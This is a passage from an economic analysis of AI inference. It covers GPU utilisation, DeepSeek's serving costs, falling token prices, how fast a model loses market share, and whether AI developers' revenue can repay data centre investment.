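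The owner of the GPUs loses money on hours that nobody rents, but a customer on a fixed-term contract pays for rented hours even when there are few requests at night or batches are only half full. A neocloud, a company that rents out GPUs, can therefore report that it has sold nearly all its capacity while its customers earn too little from tokens to renew their contracts.

### Peaks, reserves and idle time

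Demand for chatbots and coding tools rises and falls with the working day. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) plots a day of requests to Microsoft in which the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average traffic. A provider with just enough GPUs for that minute would use 59% of its capacity over the day. Traffic varies even more from second to second. In one five-minute period, the busiest second had 4.2 times the average.

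*Valve* (2026) attributes the reserve for sudden bursts to strict limits on delay. Providers also need spare capacity for failures. If a provider has two equal sites and wants either one to carry the full load if the other fails, it can use at most half of each. With five equal sites, it has to keep a fifth of its capacity free to cover the loss of one.

Long requests can make a provider buy more GPUs than its total workload seems to need. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026) examines a peak hour of Microsoft's traffic. When the system assigned requests to servers in rotation, short requests got stuck behind long ones. The median wait for a first token was 5.9 times what it would have been without interference, and one request in twenty waited at least 53 times as long as expected. Providers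 usually respond by adding servers, which are then underused much of the time.

Microsoft's researchers instead sorted requests by prompt length and sent each group to its own servers. The short prompts, about 70% of requests, could then run in batches 14 times as large as those for the longest prompts. Sorting roughly halved the number of GPUs needed for the same traffic, which saved more than any plausible drop in electricity prices would.

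Providers can also fill quiet hours with work that doesn't need an immediate answer. Batch jobs, such as summarising an archive of documents, can wait until night or stop when users return. Training can also use spare GPUs, but systems that move GPUs between tasks take tens of seconds to reload a model, which is too slow for a sudden burst of requests. Gao and colleagues keep the models for both tasks in memory and let user requests interrupt the other work. In tests with at most 64 serving GPUs, the spare capacity increased the speed of one kind of training by 1.3 to 3.3 times, compared with systems that used a fixed set of GPUs, while keeping user requests within the serving system's delay limits.

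Adjusting capacity to predicted demand can also reduce the GPU time needed to serve requests. In *SageServe* (2025), a system that did this used 25% fewer GPU-hours to process a week's traffic of more than 10 million requests. The provider could rent out the freed GPUs.

Filler work earns less than serving users at peak times, but it still helps with payback. If the 200-megawatt campus sells 70% of its hours and leaves the rest idle, it has to charge about $3.70 per GPU-hour. Selling the other 30% at $1.00 an hour would lower the price it needs for the first 70% to about $3.30.

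### What the measurements show

The largest recent data set covers 155,410 GPUs at the Chinese company Alibaba over 185 days. Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, finds that Alibaba had assigned nearly all of them to jobs, although their reported utilisation was low. Unassigned GPUs accounted for only 1.6% of the computing equipment's estimated power use. The fleet ran training and development as well as inference, and low-priority jobs used about a fifth of the power that went to workloads. Li also estimates that interrupting these jobs would save only about 59% of their power, because idle GPUs still draw electricity.

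Smaller studies find much more unused capacity. Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real requests to a small model on eight H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. On average, the requests used 18.9% of the GPUs' computing units and 14.3% of their memory. The test used a fixed number of GPUs, so it doesn't show how busy a commercial fleet is.

GPUs that serve rarely used models sit idle the most. *ModelLess* (2026) replayed a week of requests to such models and released a model's GPUs whenever no request had arrived for 60 seconds. This freed 47.8% of the GPU time. The median idle period was 62 seconds, but 59% of the freed time came in stretches of more than an hour. Other jobs could use those long stretches, though the original model would need its GPU back about 99 times a day.

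Memory use is easier to find in published studies. *Harvest* (2026) cites mean memory use of 43% in one inference-only cluster and 42% at ByteDance. In another cluster, used to develop language models, half of the GPUs used more than three quarters of their memory. Free memory suggests that batches could be larger, but memory use doesn't measure how many tokens the GPUs produced.

None of these studies reports what share of a large provider's achievable output customers pay for, which is the figure that matters most for payback. St. Amant and colleagues had access to Microsoft's production data but published ratios rather than GPU or token counts. Outsiders therefore have to assume a utilisation rate, and lowering it from 80% to 40% doubles the estimated cost per token.

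### DeepSeek's figures from 2025

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed R1, published figures for its own service in *Day 6*, an overview of its inference system. They cover the 24 hours to noon, Beijing time, on 28 February 2025. Chips and prices have changed a great deal since then, but few companies have disclosed as much detail.

In one day, DeepSeek's service processed 608 billion prompt tokens and generated 168 billion. It reused stored results for 56.3% of the prompt tokens. The service ran on 278 servers at its peak, each with eight H800 GPUs, and on an average of 226.75, or 82% of the peak. At night, DeepSeek moved servers to research and training.

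LMSYS used DeepSeek's profiling data to estimate that a server could generate 18,598 tokens a second or process 62,713 new prompt tokens a second. In live service, DeepSeek's servers generated an average of 14,800 or processed about 32,200. By a rough calculation that weights each kind of work by its amount, they achieved about 68% of the estimated throughput. If DeepSeek had kept all 278 servers on inference overnight, the figure would have been about 55%, close to the 51% in the earlier example.

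DeepSeek assumed that an H800 cost $2 an hour to lease, which put the day's cost at $87,072, or $0.52 per million generated tokens, including the cost of processing the prompts. If it had charged R1's list prices for every token, its revenue would have been $562,027, or about $12.90 per GPU-hour. The profit would have been 545% of the cost, the figure used in headlines such as Bloomberg's *DeepSeek reveals theoretical 545% profit margins on its AI models* (2025). As a share of revenue, the more usual measure of margin, it would have been 85%.

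DeepSeek's actual revenue was much lower than the theoretical figure. Many users chose its V3 model, which cost less than R1, and customers got a discount at night. The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI* notes that the website and app were free, so only developers who connected their own software to the models paid. DeepSeek needed to collect 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to cover the assumed lease, but it didn't publish how much it collected. The lease was the only cost in its calculation, which left out salaries, research and the computing used to train the models.

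## Does growing demand make up for falling token prices?

Growing demand has so far made up for falling token prices. The price of tokens of a given quality has been falling by about 70% a year, but customers have moved to better models and bought so many more tokens that they spend more in total. The owner of an installed GPU loses income only if token prices fall faster than better software raises that GPU's output. Model developers are in a harder position, because a leading new model typically loses half its share of market revenue within about four months of launch.

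### How fast are prices falling?

Estimates of the annual fall in token prices range from almost nothing to 13-fold, because they hold different things constant. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) provides three of the four estimates below, using prices and sales from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy tokens from hundreds of models. The fourth is Epoch AI's estimate from September 2026.

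| Measure | What stays constant | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| List price of models that stay on sale | The model | −14%, or +11% weighted by use |
| Average price paid per token | Nothing | −17% |
| Price at fixed quality | Capability, speed and similar features | −71% |
| Cost of a fixed benchmark score | The result | −92% (13-fold) |

Developers rarely change a model's list price after launch. Two heavily used models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V4 Flash, became more expensive because they had launched at promotional rates. The price of a given level of quality falls almost entirely because developers release better models at the same price.

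*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that list prices halve about every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, with no clear trend for flagships. The study has only 62 price observations over time, and it defines a flagship partly as a model that costs more than $5 per million prompt tokens. If a flagship's successor sells for less than that, it is not counted in the tier, which hides some of the fall in flagship prices.

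The cost of a benchmark score falls fastest because it depends on two things:

cost of a task = price per token × tokens used

Newer models often need fewer tokens to do the same work. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a second-hand account of Epoch AI's work, gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. One model needed 43 million tokens to reach a certain score, and eight months later another needed 5 million. At an unchanged token price, the cost of reaching that score would have fallen by 88%. Estimates of the fall in cost also depend heavily on the test used. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year and cites other estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold.

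When token prices fall, few customers take the whole saving. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the average price paid on OpenRouter hardly changed during 2025, at about $1 per million prompt tokens and $2 to $4 per million generated tokens. Over the same year, the median score of the models processing those tokens rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a common benchmark index. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, also found that customers keep paying for expensive models when they are clearly better.

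A company's bill can rise while token prices fall. Suppose it pays $1,000 a month for 500 million tokens at $2 per million. A year later, it could buy the same number of tokens at the same quality for $290. But if it moves to better models, its average price might fall only 17%, to $1.66 per million. If it also uses three times as many tokens, its monthly bill rises to $2,490.

### What an installed GPU earns

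A GPU's income from tokens is the product of three terms:

revenue per GPU-hour = price per million tokens × millions of tokens per GPU-hour × share of time sold

Gemmi, Polese and Melodia (2026), in *A Techno-Economic Framework for Cost Modeling and Revenue Opportunities*, use the same terms to value idle GPUs in mobile phone networks. If the share of time sold doesn't change, the price falls by a fraction *d* and the same GPU's output rises by a fraction *s*, then

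next year's revenue ÷ this year's revenue = (1 − *d*) × (1 + *s*)

A GPU's income falls only if 1 + *s* is less than 1 ÷ (1 − *d*), where *s* is the fractional increase in the tokens it generates and *d* is the fractional fall in the price per token. If the price falls 71%, the GPU has to generate 3.45 times as many tokens to earn the same amount. Both *s* and *d* must refer to tokens of the same quality. A small model that answers as well as last year's large one therefore counts as a gain in output, because the GPU can generate more of its tokens in an hour.

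A hypothetical GPU can generate 10 million tokens an hour, which sell for 50 cents per million. With paying work 60% of the time, it earns $3.00 an hour. A year later, tokens of the same quality sell for 14.5 cents per million. How much the GPU earns at that point depends on why the price fell.

| Source of the 3.45-fold gain | Old GPU's output per hour | Old GPU's revenue per hour |
|---|---|---|
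| Software only | 34.5 million | $3.00 |
| Software 2.3-fold, new hardware 1.5-fold | 23 million | $2.00 |
| Software 1.2-fold, new hardware 2.9-fold | 12 million | $1.04 |

In the first case, software improvements offset the fall in price, and the owner loses no income. In the last, most of the gain comes from new chips, and an old GPU loses 65% of its income in a year. After a second such year, it would earn 36 cents an hour, less than the 39 cents it costs to run one of the campus's GPUs. A new GPU bought for the same money would earn $3.00 an hour in all three cases.

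The middle row uses Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar for the AI chips companies bought rose about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025. If software helps old and new chips equally, and competition passes all the savings on to customers, an old chip's income falls only as fast as hardware improves. A 49% annual improvement would reduce that income by 33% a year. The campus would then need a starting rent of about $4.65 an hour, compared with $2.60 if rents held steady. However, Epoch AI's figure measures arithmetic performance, and memory speed often limits inference.

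Du attributes almost all of the fall in token costs to software and model design and none to GPUs. That would put the market close to the first row, but the software share is whatever the other measured inputs don't explain, so it can include lower profit margins, which don't raise any GPU's output. Gemmi and colleagues cite an estimate that the capability of open-weight models relative to their size doubles every 3.5 months. If all of that gain became extra output, output per GPU would grow nearly 11-fold a year, more than enough to offset a 71% fall in price.

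Some software gains favour new chips. For example, four-bit weights help most on chips with circuits for four-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks. But the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose by more than a third between October 2025 and March 2026, even as better models kept making tokens of a given quality cheaper. At least in those months, software gains and demand together must have outweighed competition from new hardware.

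### How much more customers have to buy

Better software gives every provider more tokens to sell, so the owner's income will fall unless customers buy the extra tokens. After a 50% price cut, total revenue grows only if customers buy more than twice as many tokens. After a 71% cut, they have to buy more than 3.45 times as many.

The elasticity *ε*, which earlier measured how usage responds to GPU rents, works the same way for token prices. If *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the old and new prices, and nothing else changes,

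new revenue ÷ old revenue = (*P*₁ ÷ *P*₀)^(1 − *ε*)

When token prices fall, revenue grows if the price elasticity of demand (*ε*) is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. A 71% price cut raises revenue by 86% if the elasticity is 1.5 and by 13% if it is 1.1, but reduces revenue by 31% if it is 0.7.

Demirer and colleagues estimated the price elasticity of demand by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. A host whose price was 1% lower sold about 1.1% more tokens. But many of those sales came from other hosts and did not add to the market's total, partly because OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts. The elasticity for the whole market is therefore lower, probably below 1, so a general price cut would probably reduce total revenue in the short run.

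Other evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues estimate the price elasticity of demand for a single model at about 0.7 to 2, depending on the method. *State of AI* finds demand fairly insensitive to price overall, although total use of some cheap, efficient models rose sharply as developers built them into more products. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, expects demand to become less sensitive to price as businesses build AI into products that can't work without it. Providers would then gain less from cutting prices but could charge more in a shortage.

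These short-run estimates leave out most of the growth in the market. Companies take time to find uses for AI, and better models make new uses possible, so demand grows even at unchanged prices. If it grows by a factor *D*, then

new revenue ÷ old revenue = *D* × (*P*₁ ÷ *P*₀)^(1 − *ε*)

With an elasticity of 0.7 and a 71% fall in price, total revenue grows only if *D* exceeds 1.45. GPU owners need a higher *D* because they share that revenue with everyone who adds capacity. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, total revenue must also grow 2.5-fold to keep average income per unit of computing power steady, which requires a *D* of about 3.6.

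For the biggest developers, demand has grown fast enough to make up for falling token prices. Zhang and colleagues cite figures showing that OpenAI's revenue has been growing about 3-fold a year and Anthropic's about 4.5-fold. Much of that money reaches the owners of GPUs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. However, part of this spending pays for training, and OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the most successful companies in the market.

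### Where the extra tokens come from

OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion a week in October 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives weekly totals of 0.4 trillion for December 2024 and 27 trillion for March 2026. OpenRouter's weekly traffic in October 2026 exceeded the 100 trillion tokens that Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry processed in the second quarter of 2025.

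OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, according to Nagle and Yue (2025), so some of this growth could reflect its own rising popularity. Zhang and colleagues compared its token volume with the volume Google reports across all its products, and found that OpenRouter's had grown no faster. But OpenRouter's revenue grew faster than that of the largest developers, so its revenue figures probably overstate growth in the wider market.

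Much of the increase in token use comes from AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, such as making a plan, using a search engine, reading the results and correcting mistakes. At each step, the model may have to process everything that came before. If it does, a task with 20 steps that each add 2,000 tokens produces only 40,000 tokens of new text but requires the model to process 420,000 prompt tokens. When several agents work together, they also read one another's messages.

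Providers charge much less for text whose intermediate results they have stored. Reusing those results also saves computing, so a tenfold rise in an agent's tokens brings in less than ten times the revenue and takes less than ten times the computing. Token counts are therefore a poor measure of how much demand for GPUs has grown.

Models that reason at length before answering also use more tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose argument gu-log summarises, thinks that harder problems will keep requiring more computation and that inference will be a lasting expense. Epoch AI replies that the cost of solving any given problem falls quickly. Both can be right if users keep moving on to harder problems. Data centres earn income from the spending that worries Ord, but only while users find the answers worth paying for.

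### Many hosts for the same model

Any company with enough GPUs can download an open-weight model and sell its tokens. The number of companies serving models through OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and the 14 most widely hosted open-weight models each had at least ten hosts. Since these hosts sell the same models, they have to compete on price, speed and reliability. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, prices changed in 10.5% of weekly observations for open-weight models and 0.9% for closed models, whose developers control who may sell them.

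This competition pushes the price towards the costs of the most efficient hosts. Suppose two hosts each pay $2.60 an hour for a GPU. One generates 10 million tokens an hour, at a cost of 26 cents per million, and the other generates 5 million, at 52 cents per million. If the market price is 35 cents per million, the first host earns $3.50 from a fully used hour and the second earns $1.75. The second host has to improve its software, find customers who don't choose on price alone, or stop renting the GPU.

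Open-weight models also limit what developers of closed models can charge. DeepSeek released R1 at $0.55 per million prompt tokens when OpenAI's comparable o1 cost $15. By late 2025, open-weight models cost nearly 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores.

Most customers have still stayed with closed models. Nagle and Yue find that closed models had about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens on average, even though they cost six times as much as open ones. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the open-weight share rose from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell to 25% by December as customers took up a cheap closed model from xAI. Benchmarks may miss differences that matter to buyers, who may also care about privacy, support or a familiar brand.

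Token prices are under the most pressure where an older or smaller model is good enough. Customers paid an average of 17 cents per million prompt tokens for translation, while programmers mostly chose models close to the best available. GPU owners can earn money from both kinds of work. But a host that sells tokens from open-weight models at close to cost can't pay much more than the going rent for GPUs. When GPUs are scarce, a developer with a better model can charge enough to outbid it.

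### How quickly a model loses its market

A trained model doesn't wear out, but customers leave it for better ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly they leave, using 358 model versions from 41 developers. A version is a set of trained parameters that stays fixed after release. They called a version "frontier" if it was among the most capable 10% on sale when it launched, and started measuring four weeks after launch to give customers time to adopt it.

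The median frontier model version lost half its share of OpenRouter's revenue within 12 weeks and three quarters within 20 weeks. After a year, it had about 4% of its starting share. Newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how interchangeable customers consider that developer's models. Price cuts on older models had almost no effect.

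Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an extreme case. It accounted for more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025 but lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

Zhang and colleagues explain the rate of loss with a simple formula:

yearly rate of loss = *θ* × (1 − *s*) × *g*

Here *θ* measures how strongly customers respond to capability, *s* is the version's own market share and *g* is how fast competing models improve. The estimate of *θ* is 2.74, which means that a model one standard deviation more capable than another, measured across models, gets about 15 times the share. The frontier improved by 1.03 standard deviations a year. A version with a 1.6% share therefore loses share at a rate of 2.78 a year, which leaves e^(−2.78), or about 6%, of its share after a year. A second estimate of the rate, based on which models gained the lost share,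 is 2.56, which would leave about 8%.

Frontier versions lose share faster in uses where capability matters more. A version's share halves in 9 weeks in programming and 29 weeks in role-play, but doesn't fall during the first year in translation.

A model version's revenue need not fall with its market share if the market grows fast enough. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than at the start. If the market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, the fall would have been 67% to 78%. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, while large companies that have tested and approved a particular model probably switch more slowly.

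### The chip outlasts the model

When customers abandon a model, its GPUs can run a newer one. Developers withdraw a version after a median of 16 months, so a GPU that works for six years could run four or five versions. The 96% yearly loss is therefore a poor guide to how long a chip will earn money, as long as its memory and speed suit the newer models.

The developer that rents the GPU has no such protection. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a developer with 27% of the market that stopped releasing new versions would lose nearly 90% of its share in a year. Even if every closed-model developer stopped at once, each would lose about 40% to free and open-weight alternatives that kept improving. A developer that signs a five-year lease is therefore relying on models it hasn't built yet to cover the rent.

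Each of those models has to earn back its development cost quickly. Suppose one costs $500 million to develop, and 60% of its revenue is left after the cost of serving it. If the market's revenue grows 2.7-fold a year, the version's lifetime revenue is worth only about 0.53 times its yearly rate of sales four weeks after launch, discounted at 10%. To recover the $500 million, it must by then be selling at a rate of about $1.6 billion a year:

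$500 million ÷ (0.60 × 0.53) = $1.57 billion

Developers can spread some of this cost because they often build several versions from one large training run and carry data, methods and experience into the next run. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in capability shrinks by about 40% to 50% a year, much more slowly than a single version's share does. No developer discloses how its spending is split between these longer-lasting assets and versions that customers will soon leave.

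## Are customers paying enough to cover the cost?

Customers do not yet pay enough to cover the cost of the AI data centres that companies are building. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at a yearly rate. If about $600 billion of this year's capital spending goes into AI data centres, those sites alone will need to bring in roughly $150 billion a year for five years. But the two developers' revenue has grown more than fivefold in a year. If it grew about 2.6-fold a year until late 2028, it would catch up with the cost, on fairly favourable assumptions.

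### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic published its accounts in the autumn of 2026, before it listed on the Nasdaq. Its figures below come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from investor documents and people familiar with them, as reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

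| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | About $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue compared with a year earlier | Almost 3 times | 12 times |
| Adjusted operating margin, second quarter | −150% | 19% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | −109% | 15% |

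Anthropic's lead is partly due to accounting. It counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

The adjusted margins exclude share-based pay, which cost OpenAI $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic's adjusted figure also excludes a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' donations. Without the adjustments, Anthropic lost $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before.

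Apart from the donations, Anthropic's loss came mainly from $5.0 billion of computing rented on short-term commitments, which it says costs significantly more than computing under its multi-year contracts. If the same computing had cost half as much under long contracts, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.9 billion. Some of the high short-term rents that data centre owners earned in 2026 therefore came from Anthropic, which plans to stop paying them.

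Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Price cuts and contract discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, offsetting about a tenth of the growth from other causes. OpenAI also cut prices, but its growth sped up.

Business customers who pay by usage provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, but many can cut back with little or no notice. Williams thinks Anthropic will need revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup the cost of the computing it has committed to buy.

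### An 85% margin that leaves little profit

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion, and serving those customers cost $2.4 billion:

gross margin = (16.28 − 2.4) ÷ 16.28 = 85%

In *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo treats the margin as an answer to people who doubt the business. The margin is good evidence that Anthropic sells tokens for far more than they cost to produce. OpenAI has not published a comparable margin for 2026.

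But Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. Of each dollar of revenue, about 15 cents went to serving customers and 60 cents to this research, leaving 25 cents for staff and everything else. The company says it earns more than $2 of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. The first-half totals give only $1.35, so the company is probably using a narrower measure or a shorter period.

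Research computing accounted for four fifths of Anthropic's payments to data centre owners. If Anthropic halved it, the company would look much more profitable, but the owners would lose 40% of their income from it. Anthropic can't easily do so without losing customers to rivals with newer models.

### Counting each dollar once

Adding up the AI revenue of every company in the supply chain would greatly overstate what users pay, because it counts payments between those companies as well. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. If Microsoft received $16 billion, adding that to OpenAI's revenue would give a total of $29 billion, when customers had paid only $13 billion.

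The same money can be counted a third time when Microsoft buys chips. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) puts Nvidia's data centre revenue at $75.2 billion in a single quarter of early 2026. That is almost three times what OpenAI and Anthropic together earned in the third quarter, and the rest of the chain still has to recover that cost. Wang and Chen argue that analysts should judge each layer of the industry separately.

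To count each dollar once, subtract what the companies pay one another:

money from users = total reported AI revenue − payments between AI companies

For a cloud company, this means excluding the rent it collects from developers but counting what it earns from its own AI products and from businesses that use its GPUs directly. The clouds' headline AI revenue figures and order books therefore can't simply be added to the $108 billion. For example, Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, but this will become revenue for Google only if Anthropic can raise the money from its customers or investors.

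Software companies create a similar problem at the other end of the chain. If a business pays $100 for a coding tool, and the toolmaker buys $60 of tokens from Anthropic, the two companies report $160 in revenue, but users have paid only $100.

### What one year's spending has to earn

For the industry as a whole, the yearly break-even condition is

required revenue = *K* ÷ *n* + *O* + *r* × *K*ₜ

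*K* is again the capital cost, *n* is the asset's life in years and *r* is the required return. *O* is the yearly operating cost, and *K*ₜ is the capital that investors have not yet recovered at the start of year *t*.

This calculation assumes that $600 billion of the 2026 spending, about three quarters of what the five largest American spenders plan, goes into AI data centres. With the same split as the 200-megawatt campus, $408 billion goes to equipment that lasts five years and $192 billion to buildings and power connections that last 20. At the campus's rate of 39 cents per GPU-hour, operating costs are $21 billion a year. The required return is 10%.

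| Part of the cost | First year ($ billion) | Fifth year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cost divided by life | 91 | 91 |
| Operating cost | 21 | 21 |
| Return on unrecovered capital | 60 | 24 |
| Total | 172 | 136 |

These falling amounts are worth the same as a level payment of about $150 billion a year. The owners must collect this total however many GPU-hours they sell, whereas the break-even rent depends on the number sold.

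Users have to pay more than $150 billion because only part of their money reaches data centres. Gartner, a research firm, expects that part to be at most 30% of AI revenue (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*). Apollo, an investment firm, estimates that a gigawatt costs $7 billion a year and requires $20 billion in end-user revenue, a share of 35% (Pringle, 2026, *AI investors face a 'looming math problem,' warns top economist*). Anthropic's share was much higher, at 74% in the first half of 2026 and about 59% in the third quarter, when it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure.

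| Share of users' money that reaches data centres | Revenue needed from users each year |
|---|---|
| 74% (Anthropic, first half of 2026) | $200 billion |
| 59% (Anthropic, third quarter of 2026) | $255 billion |
| 35% (Apollo) | $430 billion |
| 30% (Gartner's maximum) | $500 billion |

The shares differ partly because Anthropic sells directly to many of its users, while Gartner and Apollo include companies that build products on other people's models. Anthropic's share will also have to fall for the company to earn a good profit.

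If three quarters of the five companies' actual and projected spending for 2025 to 2027 goes into AI data centres, the data centres will cost about $1.7 trillion and need to bring in $430 billion a year by 2028. If they receive 59% of what users pay, users would have to pay about $730 billion a year, or 6.8 times the current combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies' revenue would have to grow 2.6-fold a year for two years to reach that level. Sales by other companies would lower the required growth, while a smaller share for data centres would raise it.

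### Why published estimates differ

Published estimates of the revenue that AI needs range from $650 billion to $6 trillion a year. The lowest is from JPMorgan, which calculated in November 2025 what the industry would have to earn each year, indefinitely, for a 10% return on investment through 2030. The consulting firm Bain put the figure at $2 trillion in 2025 (*$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI's scaling trend*) and at $6 trillion in 2026 (Cooter, *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments*). The last row of the table is a November 2026 forecast by Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, which Pringle reports along with Apollo's.

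| Estimate | Date | Scope | Period | Assumed return | Revenue needed | Revenue expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bain & Company | September 2025 | AI data centres of 2030 | Yearly, by 2030 | | $2 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| JPMorgan | November 2025 | AI investment through 2030 | Yearly, indefinitely | 10% | $650 billion | |
| Bain, new estimate | October 2026 | Whole AI market | Yearly, by 2031 | None; spending is 25% of revenue | $6 trillion | Up to $1.8 trillion |
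| Gartner | October 2026 | Data centre owners | Total through 2030 | 12% | $8.5 trillion | At most $3.6 trillion |
| Apollo | November 2026 | End users of 100 gigawatts | Yearly, end of 2028 | A profit margin at each layer | $1.5–2 trillion | |
| Zandi | November 2026 | AI sector | Yearly, by 2030 | Enough to satisfy investors | Nearly $780 billion | $660 billion |

JPMorgan's estimate of the required revenue, $650 billion a year, looks too low. It is less than 13% of the $5.1 trillion in total spending that the bank had forecast. After a 10% return, under 3% a year would be left for electricity, repairs and new chips, whereas the campus needs about 25% of its capital cost each year. JPMorgan raised its spending forecast to $5.5 trillion in June 2026 (Estrada, 2026, *What bubble?*). If the required revenue rose in proportion, it would now be about $700 billion a year. Estrada also gives a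 figure of $650 billion, but that is JPMorgan's forecast of the hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026.

Bain bases its $6 trillion revenue requirement on infrastructure spending, which it expects to reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031, and not on a required return. It assumes that such spending is normally about 25% of revenue. At the same ratio, its 2025 figure of $2 trillion would imply spending of $500 billion, so the estimate can triple in a year just because companies plan to build more. Apollo's figures suggest that data centre costs can take up 35% of end-user revenue, and at that ratio Bain's requirement would fall to $4.3 trillion. Most of this revenue would go to companies that sell models and applications, which would have to cover their own costs from it before making a profit.

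Gartner's $8.5 trillion is spread over several years, so it is a smaller requirement than Bain's. But it includes the full cost of data centres that will have only just opened by 2030. Gartner expects $7.5 trillion of capital spending from 2025 to 2030, including $6 trillion in the last four years. Suppose spending rises evenly from $1.2 trillion in 2027 to $1.8 trillion in 2030 and everything lasts six years. By the end of 2030, owners would have used up only about $3.0 trillion of what they bought. A 12% return on the unrecovered capital would add $1.5 trillion, and operating costs at the campus's rate would add $0.6 trillion.

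On that basis, the owners need about $5.2 trillion by the end of 2030, and the shortfall is $1.6 trillion instead of $4.9 trillion, which is still a large loss. Gartner's $3.6 trillion counts only the part of AI revenue that reaches data centres. If that part is 30%, the figure implies that customers will spend $12 trillion on AI over the period.

Revenue forecasts are not comparable either. Pringle cites one from the bank UBS, which expects AI revenue of more than $3.1 trillion by 2030 after six years of 30% annual growth. That implies about $640 billion in 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic were still small. Apollo's growth rates imply current revenue of about $290 billion. Both figures must include much more than the two developers' sales, and UBS may well be counting money that passes between companies.

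### Zandi's warning

Zandi argues that the cost of supporting the growing stock of chips and buildings is rising faster than revenue because businesses take time to put AI to use, competition keeps prices down, and chips quickly become obsolete. He expects AI investment to return about 4% a year by 2030, roughly what investors could get from long-dated US government bonds without the risk.

Zandi estimates that the after-tax shortfall is about 12% of all the capital invested in AI and 18% of the shareholders' part. That must be a total over several years, because $120 billion would be 12% of only $1 trillion. The percentage is higher for shareholders because they own only part of the capital and lenders are paid first. Zandi thinks AI share prices could fall substantially as a result, depending on how much of the shortfall investors already expect.

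Zandi's revenue and cost figures are both open to doubt. To reach $660 billion by 2030 on their own, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to grow by about 57% a year, a small fraction of their growth over the past year. His revenue forecast assumes a sharp slowdown, and Anthropic's third quarter may be an early sign of one. His annual cost of $780 billion also looks low. At the campus's rate, it would support about $3.1 trillion of data centres, while JPMorgan and Gartner expect companies to spend $5.5 trillion to $7.5 trillion by 2030. If companies build that much, revenue of $660 billion would fall short of costs by far more than Zandi describes.

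### Returns that never appear as inference sales

Some companies use their GPUs to improve products they already sell. Meta accounts for about 18% of the five companies' planned spending in 2026 and earns its money mainly from advertising. Better models can help it choose posts that keep people on its apps longer and advertisements they are more likely to act on. Comparing only token sales with all five companies' capital spending therefore makes the shortfall look larger than it is.

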